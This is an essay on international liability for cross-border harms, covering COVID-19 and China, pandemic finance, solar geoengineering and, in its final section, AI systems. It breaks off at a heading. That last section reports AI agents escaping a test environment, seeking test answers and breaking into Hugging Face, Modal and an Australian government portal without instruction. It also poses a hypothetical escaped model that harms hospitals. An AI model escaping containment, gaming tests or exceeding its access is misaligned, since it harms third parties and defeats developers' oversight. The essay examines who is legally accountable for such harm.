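The best evidence of a breach concerns the first three weeks. WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the Wuhan health commission's website. It asked China for details on 1 January and got a late reply on 3 January. Chinese laboratories had sequenced nearly all of the virus's genome by 27 December, but the sequence did not become public until 11 January. Officials reprimanded doctors who had warned their colleagues and did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people.

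China maintains that it reported the outbreak promptly. An American intelligence report in 2020 found that local officials had hidden information from Beijing, which might make the central government less blameworthy. But this would be a weak legal defence, because international law treats the acts of local officials as acts of the state.

Proving how much harm the delay caused would be harder. A 2020 modelling study by Shengjie Lai and colleagues estimated that China would have had 66% fewer cases by the end of February if it had imposed its controls a week earlier. But a warning helps other countries only if they act on it. WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, and an independent panel that reviewed the response called February a "lost month" because so many governments waited. Taiwan, which began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December, had only seven COVID-19 deaths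 in 2020. A government that ignored the January warning would struggle to show that it would have acted on an earlier one.

A claimant would also need a court that could hear a case against China. WHO's constitution lets members take disputes about the constitution to the International Court of Justice. Some lawyers have suggested using this clause, since the constitution requires members to report on disease. The judges would first have to accept that a complaint about the Health Regulations counts as a dispute about the constitution. No state has made that argument to the court.

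### Where the virus came from

The virus may have passed to people from wild animals. Many of the earliest known patients had links to the Huanan market in Wuhan, which sold live animals that can catch such viruses. Swabs from the market contained genetic material from both the virus and raccoon dogs. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and doctors may have found more cases there partly because they were looking for them there.

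The other main possibility is a research-related accident. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had a large collection of bat coronaviruses and ran experiments on them, but no public evidence shows that the institute had the COVID-19 virus, or a close enough ancestor, before the outbreak.

WHO's advisory group concluded in June 2025 that the available evidence favoured spread from animals, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not provided the information it requested. US intelligence agencies have disagreed about the virus's origin, mostly with low confidence in their conclusions.

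The origin would affect a legal claim less than the political argument suggests.

| Basis for a claim | What the claimant would have to prove |
|---|---|
| Spread from the wildlife trade | China failed to take reasonable care in regulating a trade that SARS had shown to be dangerous |
| Laboratory accident | The laboratory's safety, or the state's supervision of it, was inadequate |
| Concealment, whatever the origin | China broke the Health Regulations, and other countries suffered more as a result |

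Whether the no-harm rule covers the spread of disease is not settled. Even if it does, China would owe nothing for a leak from a laboratory that had taken every reasonable precaution.

### Missouri sues China

Americans brought almost 30 lawsuits over the pandemic against China and Chinese institutions in US courts. In April 2020, Missouri filed one of the first, against nine defendants including the Chinese government, the Communist Party and the Wuhan Institute of Virology. As Transnational Litigation Blog's *Further Thoughts About Missouri’s COVID Suit Against China* explains, the state accused them of conducting dangerous virus research, concealing information, letting the virus spread, and hoarding protective equipment such as masks.

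Under the US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, a foreign state is immune from lawsuits unless an exception applies. One exception covers commercial activity with a direct effect in the United States. In *The State of Missouri v. The Peoples Republic of China* (Stras, 2024), the appeals court used this exception to allow only the claim that China had hoarded masks, reasoning that private companies can also do so. State immunity blocked the claims about how the pandemic started and spread.

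China refused to take part in Missouri's lawsuit. Missouri still had to present satisfactory evidence, but the judge accepted its evidence as true because nobody disputed it. In its *Memorandum and Judgment* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri found that China had taken over factories and bought up masks while hiding how serious the outbreak was, and that this broke American monopoly law. The judge noted the disagreement over the virus's origin but did not resolve it.

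| Missouri's award | |
|---|---|
| Extra spending on protective equipment | $0.12 billion |
| Tax revenue lost, or expected to be lost, from 2020 to 2051 | $8.04 billion |
| Total damage | $8.16 billion |
| Judgment, after tripling under monopoly law | $24.49 billion |

Without the tax forecast and the tripling, Missouri would have won about $123 million, or half a percent of the judgment. The forecast depends on separating the effect of China's hoarding from everything else that hurt Missouri's economy. Transnational Litigation Blog's *The $24 Billion Judgment Against China in Missouri's COVID Suit* calls the damages calculation "fanciful" and points out that Missouri was among the last states to order people to stay at home. It also questions whether the court could triple the damages, because the immunity law bars punitive damages against a foreign state.

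In November 2025 a Mississippi court entered a similar judgment against five Chinese defendants for more than $25 billion, of which only about $4 billion was for actual losses. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *New Developments in U.S. Covid Litigation Against China* (2025), the judge set penalties of $1,000 for each of about 20.8 million hoarded masks, gloves and other items, and $500 for each of 4,150 deaths. Mississippi had dropped its claim against the Chinese Academy of Sciences when the academy hired a lawyer and might have contested the case.

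### Missouri tries to collect

Winning the case did not give Missouri access to China's money. American law protects a foreign state's property separately, and more strongly, than it protects the state from being sued. Missouri can seize property only if a defendant owns it, so it cannot take a farm that belongs to a private Chinese company. For the government defendants, it must also show that the property was used for the activity behind the claim. China holds hundreds of billions of dollars in US government bonds, but to seize them Missouri would have to show that China had used them to hoard masks.

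In November 2025 Missouri asked the US State Department to deliver the judgment to six of the nine defendants, a step the state must complete before seizing anything. The Missouri Attorney General's Office said the court had proved that China "caused and exacerbated" the pandemic, but the judgment did not go that far because the only claim left was about hoarding.

On 31 August 2026, Hubei's government and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, both defendants, asked the federal court to cancel the judgment, according to the Epoch Times, a newspaper strongly opposed to the Chinese government. They argued that the court had no power to hear the case and had interfered in foreign affairs. Missouri replied that their request came too late. The academy may also have a good technical argument, because Missouri served the lawsuit on it by email, which Chinese law does not allow private parties to do.

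China has also retaliated in its own courts. Wuhan's city government, the academy and the virology institute sued Missouri and several of its current and former attorneys general for defamation. The Straits Times' *Chinese court hears COVID defamation case against US state of Missouri* (2026) reports that a Wuhan court accepted the case in November 2026 and that the claimants are reportedly seeking 356 billion yuan, or about $53 billion.

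Missouri probably owns nothing in China that the court could seize. But Transnational Litigation Blog's *China's Covid Countersuit* warns that if Missouri took Chinese state property, China's immunity law would let its courts reduce their protection of American property in return. The rest of the United States could then lose property because of Missouri's lawsuit.

The same reasoning could apply to other countries' conduct in the pandemic. Rich countries bought far more vaccine than they needed in 2021 while poor countries waited. If a state can be sued abroad for keeping masks for its own people, it could presumably be sued for keeping vaccines too. This is a good reason to have a common rule that all governments accept beforehand, but it doesn't make them likely to agree on one.

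### What governments agreed afterwards

Governments amended the International Health Regulations in 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025 for every state that had not rejected them. The amendments create a higher level of alert called a pandemic emergency, a committee to help countries carry out the rules, and a mechanism to help poorer countries find money for doing so. They add no duty to compensate. The United States rejected the amendments and left WHO in January 2026.

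The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which governments adopted in May 2025, doesn't make a state liable for an outbreak either. Earlier drafts had an article on liability, but it concerned injuries from vaccines. As under the Health Regulations, arbitration between states requires both sides' consent.

The Agreement's main bargain is instead that countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and manufacturers would share medical products. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their output of vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO, at least half of it as a donation. Governments left the details to an annex, which they aimed to finish by May 2026. Countries cannot sign the Agreement until they have adopted the annex, and the Agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

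Offering vaccines in return for samples gives governments some reason to report outbreaks, which arguably makes it a better incentive than liability. A government that expects a bill for trillions of dollars has a strong reason to hide the first cases, and it is usually the only party that knows about them in a new outbreak. Making states liable only for concealment could keep both incentives, because prompt reporting would protect them. The existing International Health Regulations already support such a claim in theory, but provide no forum for bringing it.

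### Paying people injured by vaccines

Compensation was easier to arrange for the much smaller harm caused by vaccines. Manufacturers would not supply COVID-19 vaccines unless governments protected them from lawsuits. Poorer countries risked either facing claims they could not afford or leaving injured people with nobody to sue. COVAX, the international programme that bought and distributed vaccines, therefore set up a no-fault compensation scheme in 2021 for 92 low- and middle-income economies.

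People who suffered a permanent impairment after receiving a COVAX vaccine could qualify for compensation, as could the relatives of those who died. Claimants needed medical evidence linking the injury or death to the vaccine, but did not have to prove that anyone was at fault. They applied free of charge to a private claims administrator instead of a court. Those who accepted an award gave up the right to sue.

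Donors funded the compensation through a charge of about 10 cents on each vaccine dose, backed by private insurance. On a billion doses, the charge would raise $100 million. The award for a death was 12 times the country's annual GDP per person. In a country with a GDP per person of $2,000, the family would get $24,000, and someone with a 50% impairment would get $12,000.

The formula kept the scheme affordable, but it valued a death in a country with an output of $5,000 per person at two and a half times as much as a death in a country with an output of $2,000 per person. Cover also depended on whether a dose came through COVAX. If a clinic used both COVAX vaccines and vaccines the government had bought separately, two patients with the same injury could have different rights.

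Still, the scheme shows that an international fund can promise compensation across dozens of legal systems without a treaty. Some scholars have proposed no-fault schemes for harm from AI. But the vaccine scheme had unusually favourable conditions, none of which hold for the disease itself: serious injuries were rare, every dose was recorded, and donors could collect the charge before anyone was hurt.

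### Pandemic bonds

The World Bank had tried to arrange money for pandemics in advance. In 2017 it sold $320 million of bonds that paid a high rate of interest, but investors would lose some or all of their money if a serious outbreak occurred. Similar contracts with investors added $105 million. The payouts would go to the poorest countries, and donor governments, mainly Japan and Germany, helped pay the cost.

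These were parametric payouts, so nobody had to prove cause or loss, but an outbreak had to meet several conditions at once:

- At least 84 days had passed since the outbreak began.
- The disease had killed at least 250 people in the countries covered, with more deaths needed for the largest payouts.
- At least 20 people had died in a second country.
- The number of cases was still growing at a set rate.

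An Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people without triggering the bonds, because very few died in any other country. The World Bank's facility sent some money from a separate cash fund, but the investors lost nothing.

COVID-19 did trigger a payout. The 84-day waiting period ended in late March 2020, but the growth test delayed the payout further, and the company that checked the figures confirmed only on 17 April that every condition had been met. By then the disease had killed around 150,000 people worldwide. The facility paid a total of $195.84 million, the maximum for a coronavirus, to 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each. It had transferred all the money by the end of September.

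The payout was about $1.40 for every $100,000 of the $13.8 trillion in lost output. The comparison is slightly unfair because the money was meant to fund an early response, not to compensate for losses. But the trigger had a 12-week wait, so the money could not finance an early response. The World Bank dropped its plans for a second round of bonds.

A better-designed pandemic bond could pay out sooner, but with more false alarms and higher interest. It could do little about the scale of the losses. Covering even 1% of the lost output would take $138 billion, more than twice the value of all the catastrophe bonds on the market in 2025, most of which covered storms and earthquakes. Investors accept hurricane risk partly because a storm in Florida does not usually hurt the rest of their portfolio, whereas in a pandemic their shares would probably fall at the same time.

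### Insurance for dangerous laboratories

Research accidents are the only part of pandemic risk where it is obvious whom to charge in advance. In 2004, for example, the SARS virus escaped from a laboratory in Beijing, infected nine people and killed one of them. Many scientists also suspect that a vaccine trial or laboratory accident caused a worldwide flu epidemic in 1977.

Sebastian Farquhar, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Andrew Snyder-Beattie proposed in 2017 that the price of risky research should include the harm it might do to the public. A regulator could estimate the risk and charge for it, or the law could require liability insurance and let insurers set the premium. Funders would then compare a project's scientific value with its full cost. A safer laboratory would pay less, and a funder could get the same knowledge more cheaply by choosing a harmless strain of the virus.

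The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby had published an estimate of the risk in 2014. They considered experiments that make dangerous flu viruses spread more easily, and put the expected toll at between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory did such work. The low end works roughly like this:

- The chance that someone in the laboratory gets infected in a given year is 0.2%.
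- The chance that this infection starts a pandemic is 5%, so the yearly chance of a pandemic is 0.2% × 5%, or 1 in 10,000.
- A pandemic infects 24% of about 7 billion people and kills 1% of those infected, or roughly 17 million people.
- The expected toll is 17 million ÷ 10,000, or about 1,700 deaths a year, close to the published 2,000.

If each death is valued at $1 million, the laboratory should pay $1.7 billion a year. That is far more than such a laboratory spends on research, so a premium this large would amount to a ban.

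Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist who had done such experiments, replied that these figures came from ordinary high-security laboratories working with other germs. His own laboratory had extra barriers and vaccinated staff, and many of its strains were built to be less able to infect people. He calculated that it would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. Assuming the same 17 million deaths, the fair premium would be about $500 a year.

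Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that Fouchier had put too much faith in his safety measures and given too little weight to human error. They seem right. A figure of 33 billion years applies to a laboratory where equipment and people behave as planned, but in most known escapes someone made a mistake or didn't notice one. Still, Fouchier was right that an average for all laboratories can be unfair to a careful one, which is a reason to let premiums vary.

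An insurer can do very little with two estimates that differ by a factor of more than 3 million. The research may also prevent deaths, by helping scientists to recognise dangerous viruses or design vaccines, and a laboratory cannot charge the world for that benefit. Under Farquhar and his colleagues' approach, funders can still pay the higher price when they think the benefit justifies it. However, they will compare that price with their own budgets, so governments might need to subsidise the most useful work.

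Charging funders rather than laboratories has a practical advantage because it can work across borders. American public money supported some of the bat coronavirus research in Wuhan before the pandemic. If the United States had required insurance for every risky project it financed, the requirement would have applied in Wuhan too, regardless of Chinese law, but not to work that China funded itself.

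The insurance would do much more for deterrence than for victims. At $1 million a death, the pandemic in the example would produce $17 trillion in claims, which no insurer could pay. If the policy had a limit of $1 billion, each family would get about $59. The insurer could also refuse to pay until someone proved that the virus had come from the laboratory.

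## Solar geoengineering and compensation for side effects

Unlike a laboratory leak, solar geoengineering would affect other countries on purpose, by changing their climate. In the most studied method, stratospheric aerosol injection, aircraft would release sulphur dioxide about 20 kilometres up, where it would form tiny droplets that reflect a little sunlight back into space. Large volcanic eruptions have the same effect. The planet cooled by about 0.5°C in the two years after Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, according to Brookings' *The fair compensation problem of geoengineering*. The droplets fall out within a year or two, so aircraft would need to keep flying for decades. If the flights stopped suddenly, the warming they had been masking would return quickly.

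Flights to release the aerosols might cost several billion dollars a year, which many governments could afford, so a single country could cool the planet. Most countries might gain from this. But rainfall would not return to its old pattern everywhere, and some people could lose their harvests because of another government's choice. They would know which government had released the aerosols, but might not be able to prove that the aerosols had caused the loss.

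### The case that liability could work

In 2015, Horton, Parker and Keith set out to show that governments could build a liability scheme for stratospheric aerosols. They divided the possible damage into three kinds.

| Kind of harm | Example | Likelihood | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of the particles | More acid rain | Certain | Very low |
| | Further damage to the ozone layer near the poles | High | Low |
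| Changes in the climate | Disrupted Asian and African monsoons | Unknown | High |
| | Drier soil in the tropics | Medium | Unknown, possibly high |
| Lost benefits of warming | Less Arctic shipping and drilling, poorer northern harvests | Varies | Varies |

The models reviewed suggest that solar geoengineering would bring most regions closer to their preindustrial climate, and that monsoons would change less than in a warmer world without it. A minority of regions might still be worse off than under warming alone.

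Horton and colleagues assume that the worst-hit countries would suffer damage of about 1% of GDP, or $10 billion for a country the size of Indonesia and $100 billion for one the size of China. They take the percentage from estimates of what climate change will cost, so it is more a placeholder than a forecast. These figures cover a single year, and if the damage continued for 20 years, Indonesia's loss would be $200 billion.

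They argue that for all but the largest countries, existing international schemes already deal with sums within a factor of ten of this. That comparison is generous because it relies on the upper limit of the oil funds, which no spill has reached, and on a $5 billion trade ruling, which allows retaliatory tariffs but doesn't make anyone pay. Indonesia's loss in a single year would be about ten times what the oil funds have paid since 1978. Iraq's $52.4 billion is a better precedent for the scale, but Iraq paid because it had lost a war.

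Horton and colleagues take from the Space Liability Convention the idea that states should be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault. They see geoengineering as a public activity and doubt that any company could insure itself against the damage. A state that releases aerosols clearly corresponds to the Convention's "launching state". They expect any major power that stayed out of the project to insist on strict liability, but admit that such liability could deter every potential deployer even if all countries wanted the cooling.

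A state that deployed solar geoengineering probably could not defend itself by arguing that it was trying to prevent something worse. Horton and colleagues found no legal precedent for that defence. They cite a 1905 Minnesota case in which the court held a surgeon liable for operating on a patient's left ear, which he had found to be in worse condition than the right ear he had permission to operate on.

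The oil spill treaties offer a model for funding compensation. A fund that collected contributions in advance would reassure potential victims, and claiming from a fund is less hostile than claiming from a government. Governments could make fossil fuel companies pay into it. Governments have also repeatedly raised the limits on compensation for oil spills after large spills, and a geoengineering scheme would need similar flexibility because some side effects would be unexpected. Horton and colleagues suggest that if an international body decided to deploy geoengineering, that body could be liable instead of its members. It could then pay compensation only from the money its members gave it.

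To assess causation, they again rely on the fraction of attributable risk, comparing the probability of a drought with and without the aerosols. English courts have sometimes accepted that a factor caused an event if it more than doubled the risk. Japanese courts have awarded compensation in proportion to the probability of causation, including in a case about Minamata disease, a form of mercury poisoning.

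The effects of a large, sudden deployment would stand out against ordinary weather, so its victims could prove their case more easily. A slow, gentle deployment would probably do less damage but leave the people it harmed with little evidence. Governments might also file doubtful claims that nobody could disprove. Courts that accepted evidence linking harm to aerosols would find it hard to reject similar evidence for carbon dioxide, which gives large emitters a reason to oppose the compensation system.

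Horton and colleagues conclude that agreement would be enormously difficult, but that liability is "unlikely to pose an insuperable obstacle" to deployment. They make a good case that the legal components exist. Their argument is weakest on payment, since nobody could force a deploying state to honour an award, and the fund they propose in response would depend on voluntary contributions from states.

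### Why critics doubt that a scheme could be fair

Szerszynski, Kearnes and colleagues (2013) argue in *Why solar radiation management geoengineering and democracy won't mix* that nobody could attribute liability definitively, "even in principle". Every unusual season after deployment would start a dispute, and the evidence would come from computer models of what the climate would have been without geoengineering. The deploying governments would probably have used similar models to justify deployment.

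Their argument is too strong if it means courts need certainty, because courts regularly decide smoking and radiation cases on probabilities. It is more convincing as a prediction about politics. Climate models are less reliable for regional rainfall than for temperature, and most of the expensive claims would be about rainfall. A government that disliked a result could easily find experts to attack it.

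Svoboda and Irvine (2014), in *Ethical and Technical Challenges in Compensating for Harm*, think that a just scheme would face "severe difficulties" even if scientists could settle the causes. They consider three rules for who should pay, and each gives a troubling result in some case:

- If the deployers pay, a poor island that joins them to escape the rising sea could owe money it doesn't have.
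- If the beneficiaries pay, a state that fought against deployment could owe money because its weather happened to improve.
- If the rich pay, a wealthy state that warned everyone against the project could owe money for ignoring nothing and causing nothing.

The philosopher Robert Garcia replied that the island's share of the compensation would be as small as its contribution to the project. Svoboda and Irvine point out in *Response to Commentaries* that the flights could be cheap and the damage enormous. Suppose the flights cost $5 billion a year and the island contributes $1 million, or 0.02%. If the flights cause $100 billion in damage, the island owes $20 million, about a third of the yearly output of a country like Tuvalu.

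Horton (2014), in *Solar Geoengineering*, objects that no public policy meets a standard of ethical certainty, and that the oil funds work well without meeting one. He also cites models in which a moderate amount of geoengineering leaves no region worse off. Svoboda and Irvine answer that harm falls on individual people, and that average conditions in a province can improve while some of its farmers go bankrupt. Other victims, such as someone whose skin cancer may have come from ozone loss, could never prove their claims.

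Wong, Douglas and Savulescu argue in *Compensation for Geoengineering Harms and No-Fault Climate Change Compensation* that these problems are less specific to geoengineering than critics suppose, because compensation for climate change raises them too. A no-fault fund for all climate damage would not need to separate the effects of aerosols from those of emissions. The loss and damage fund already works that way, but it lacks money.

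### Insurance against a failed monsoon

In *Multilateral parametric climate risk insurance* (2019), Horton and Keith try to avoid the question of causation. States that wanted to deploy solar geoengineering would offer every other state parametric insurance at a reduced price in return for a promise not to obstruct deployment. The policy would pay whenever the weather crossed an agreed threshold, whether the cause was aerosols, greenhouse gases or chance.

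Suppose a country's monsoon normally brings 900 millimetres of rain. Its insurance policy pays $20 million for every millimetre below 750, up to $3 billion. One year, rain gauges and satellites record only 680 millimetres. That is 70 millimetres below the threshold, so the fund sends the government $1.4 billion within a few weeks, without anyone having to prove why the rain failed.

The price depends on what the deploying states expect geoengineering to do. In this example they expect it to reduce droughts, so they offer the policy for $120 million a year instead of the $200 million it would cost in a warmer world. They must cover any shortfall. These figures exclude running costs.

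| | Average yearly payout | Premium | Yearly cost to deploying states |
|---|---|---|---|
| No geoengineering | $200 million | $200 million | None |
| Geoengineering works as they expect | $120 million | $120 million | None |
| Geoengineering makes droughts worse | $350 million | $120 million | $230 million |

The insured country saves $80 million a year in premiums whether or not the deploying states' models are right. The deploying states lose money on average only if their models are wrong, in which case a ten-year policy would cost them $2.3 billion. By offering the insurance, they bet on their own models, which gives them a reason to do more research first. If they refused to insure a country's monsoon at the price their models implied, that country would have good reason to doubt the models.

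### What the insurance leaves out

States that deploy solar geoengineering would have to pay for natural droughts as well as any they caused. This is reasonable because it avoids years of litigation, but it makes the insurance more expensive to fund.

A policy with a rainfall threshold can also fail to pay after a disaster. If the 900 millimetres fell in a few violent storms with five dry weeks in between, the crops could die and the country would get nothing. Insurers call this basis risk. Even when a policy pays, the payout may be far below the loss. If the drought in the example cost $5 billion, the $1.4 billion would cover 28% of it. After Hurricane Melissa caused $8.8 billion in physical damage in Jamaica in 2025, the country received about $240 million from parametric insurance and a catastrophe bond.

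Horton, Lefale and Keith (2020), in *Parametric Insurance for Solar Geoengineering*, looked at how an insurance pool for Pacific island countries had worked. The pool paid Tonga $1.3 million within ten days of a cyclone in 2014, which was more than half of the country's contingency budget. The Solomon Islands got nothing for floods that year because forecasters had classed the storm as a tropical depression instead of a cyclone, and its government left the scheme. Vanuatu received $1.9 million after Cyclone Pam in 2015, when its losses came to about $450 million. It also left, after rain from a storm that didn't qualify mixed with volcanic ash and fell as acid rain. The policies had worked as written, but like the World Bank's pandemic bonds, they could still leave victims with little or nothing.

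Sulphur aerosols are known to cause acid rain, but an insurance policy based on total rainfall would not cover it, nor would it cover ozone loss or slow changes such as drying soil. Such a policy could also distort the deploying states' choices, because they would save money by protecting the insured rainfall, even if uninsured harms got worse.

A discount on insurance premiums is worth little to a country that pays only a small share of them. Rich countries and the World Bank paid at least 86% of the premium for every member of the Pacific insurance pool except the Cook Islands, which paid its own. Many Pacific governments think that polluting countries should pay for climate insurance anyway.

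Horton, Lefale and Keith therefore revised the proposal. Rich states that wanted to deploy would pay some of the insurance costs of rich states that objected, and could pass their own expected savings on to the islands. They think the rich objectors' consent matters more because those states could retaliate with trade or financial sanctions. This is probably realistic, but it means focusing mostly on countries that could punish the deployer, even though the people most exposed to a failed monsoon live elsewhere.

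Aerosols would also affect every member of an insurance pool at once, so the states backing it might face claims from much of Asia and Africa in the same year. Horton and Keith accept that compensation would not satisfy governments that object to geoengineering on principle or fear it will weaken efforts to cut emissions.

### Which climate to compare with

Compensation is meant to cover the difference between what happened and what should or would have happened. For geoengineering, the choice of which alternative to compare against can determine who owes compensation to whom. *A Model of Solar Radiation Management Liability* (Pfrommer 2018) divides any liability regime into two parts, the definition of harm and the standard of liability, because both affect a deploying state's incentives.

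Suppose these are the yearly outputs of two countries in three different climates.

| | Hot country | Cold country |
|---|---|---|
| The old climate | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| A warmer world without geoengineering | $90 billion | $103 billion |
| The actual world, with geoengineering | $96 billion | $101 billion |

Compared with the old climate, the hot country has lost $4 billion and the cold one has gained $1 billion, so the deploying states would owe the hot country $4 billion a year. Compared with the warmer world, the hot country has gained $6 billion, while the cold one has lost the $2 billion it would have gained from longer growing seasons and ice-free ports. The deploying states would then owe the cold country $2 billion and the hot country nothing. If beneficiaries had to pay, the hot country would help compensate the cold one.

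The Chorzów standard of full reparation supports using the warmer world as the baseline, since that is what would have existed without the aerosols. Svoboda and Irvine note that the old climate is easier to use because people observed it. The warmer world has to be estimated, and the estimate depends on how much carbon dioxide countries would have emitted. If they would have cut emissions sharply, the hot country's output might have been $98 billion without the aerosols, which would then have cost it $2 billion after all. The deploying states would therefore want to argue that emissions would have been very high. If they were also the largest emitters, they would be reducing what they owe by arguing that their own emissions would have done more damage.

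One solution is to separate the effects of warming from those of the aerosols. In the table, warming cost the hot country $10 billion and the aerosols reduced that loss by $6 billion, so the country would claim the remaining $4 billion from emitters, not deployers. This is fairer than charging the whole loss to a country that paid for the flights but emitted little. A treaty could also exclude the cold country's claim, on the grounds that no country has a right to profit from others' pollution. Horton, Parker and Keith think such claims would need prior political agreement in any case.

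National totals can also hide losses within a country. The hot country's gain of $6 billion might consist of $9 billion saved on the coast and $3 billion lost by inland farmers. If compensation under the treaty depended only on these totals, the farmers would have to rely on their own government for help.

Parametric insurance still requires a choice of baseline, but it lets governments make that choice at a better time, before they know who will lose. In the monsoon example, they would negotiate both the threshold of 750 millimetres, which is based on past rainfall, and the discount, which is measured against a warmer world.

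### Companies, bans and the United Nations

As of 2026, no treaty decides who would pay for damage from solar geoengineering. Under the no-harm rule, a state that had studied the risks, consulted other countries and started cautiously could argue that it had exercised due diligence and owed nothing. This argument would be weaker than that of a government whose factory exploded, because the state would have changed the weather deliberately and its own models might have predicted the damage.

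Horton, Parker and Keith expected the risk of liability to keep private companies from running solar geoengineering projects. But investors gave Stardust, an Israeli-American start-up, $60 million in 2025 to develop reflective particles, which it says it would deploy only for governments. If Stardust lost a $10 billion claim, the full $60 million would cover only 0.6% of it. A rule like the one for satellites would solve this problem, because the state that hired the company and the state whose airfields it used would both be liable.

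The American company Make Sunsets sells "cooling credits" and releases balloons filled with sulphur dioxide, though too little to measurably affect the climate. Mexico announced in 2023 that it would ban such experiments after the company launched balloons there without permission. Tennessee banned geoengineering in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. In Florida, offenders face up to five years in prison and a $100,000 fine. These laws might stop a local launch, but they can't keep out aerosols that another country releases, and they provide no compensation for any damage those aerosols cause.

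The UN has made little progress on geoengineering. In 2019, a proposal at the UN Environment Assembly to assess geoengineering failed, partly because the United States and the European Union disagreed. In 2024, the Assembly could not even agree to set up a group of experts to study solar geoengineering. African environment ministers have called for an international agreement not to use it.

Governments found it easier to ban Antarctic mining and waste exports to poor countries than to agree on who would pay for the damage, and the same may be true of solar geoengineering. But a ban would bind only the countries that joined it. If a government outside the ban began spraying aerosols after a heatwave had killed millions of its people, the countries that lost rainfall because of the spraying would have no compensation fund to claim from.

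## Who answers today when an AI system does harm abroad

A government that cooled the planet would do so deliberately, but an AI system can do harm that nobody intended. In July 2026, AI models built by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into other organisations' computers without being told to. The damage was small, but no court has settled who pays when an AI system does harm that its developer did not intend, at home or abroad.

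### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills in an environment it had tried to cut off from the internet. The models were working as agents, AI systems that take actions on a computer instead of only answering questions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got out of the environment and searched for answers to their test. From about 10 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also broke into an application at the cloud company Modal and parts of OpenAI's own network.

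The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and two days later the company disclosed that its models were responsible. It isolated the main model, delayed some training and tightened its controls. One of its teams had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not grasp how serious it was.

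Hugging Face's chief executive decided not to sue and asked for $100 million worth of computing power instead, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026).

Another break-in clearly crossed a border. In June, OpenAI's agents entered a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. They did not reach anyone's medical records. The Australian government learned of the break-in only about three months later. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that OpenAI apologised.

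Now suppose the harm had been severe. A model being tested in California escapes and corrupts the software that hospitals in 30 countries use to set drug doses. Two thousand patients die, and businesses lose $50 billion while the hospitals and their suppliers are closed.

### Suing the developer in the United States

The families' most obvious claim is negligence. They would have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the deaths. The developer would probably reply that it took sensible precautions and could not have foreseen what the model did. That defence has been weaker since the July 2026 incident. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot", so other developers can hardly claim they never imagined an escape.

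A 2025 California law also bars a company that developed or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. The company can still argue that its conduct did not cause the injury or that others share the blame, as Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* explains.

When several parties share the blame, victims can recover less if one of them can't pay. Suppose a family wins $1 million for lost income and $1 million for the loss of companionship, and the jury assigns 60% of the fault to the developer and 40% to a bankrupt software supplier. Under California law, the family can collect all of the first million from the developer but only 60% of the second, for a total of $1.6 million.

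Proving carelessness is hard when nobody agrees on what careful testing looks like. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), thinks courts can sometimes infer fault from the event itself, as when a driverless car runs a red light. Fault is harder to infer when a model escapes, because there is no equivalent of the traffic code for containing one, but the standard of care can become stricter as good practice spreads. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main law for advanced AI.

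Victims could not recover most of the $50 billion anyway. American courts generally refuse negligence claims for lost business when the claimant suffered no injury or property damage. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, California's Supreme Court rejected such claims from local shops whose customers had moved away. An American court would probably also reject a claim from a pharmacy in São Paulo that lost two weeks' trade because the hospital next door had closed.

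Product liability fits this example poorly. It covers defective products that a company sells or distributes, and the developer had not sold the model to anyone. Courts are also still deciding when software counts as a product. Product liability might help if a customer's agent had done the damage.

That leaves strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, which would not require the families to prove fault. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a neighbour who blasts dynamite or keeps a pet tiger. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, the activity must be uncommon and must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil thinks training the most advanced models is clearly uncommon, since it takes enormous computing power, and expects the dispute to be about the risk. Ryan Calo, another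 law professor, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability if they see AI as socially useful.

I think Calo is right for now. OpenAI itself attributed the July incident to inadequate safeguards, and if reasonable safeguards would have prevented an escape, the developer was negligent. The argument for strict liability will get stronger if models keep escaping from developers that did everything reasonable.

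In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, Tucker (2026) quotes a software company's security chief who compared AI models to a tiger whose owner is to blame for not locking the cage. That standard is more lenient to AI companies than the law is to tiger owners, who normally have to pay for the harm even if the cage was locked.

Hacking law is of limited use because the main federal statute requires proof of intent. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), a recent appeals court ruling means that an AI agent can't break the hacking law but its user might. In September, a public interest group called LASST filed the first lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that OpenAI's staff knew of the unauthorised access or deliberately ignored it. The group wants an injunction against further hacking (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following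 Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigators who call agents "rogue" risk helping the company defend itself. They are right, because a negligence case depends on what managers decided about the test, not on what the model was like.

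### The European rules

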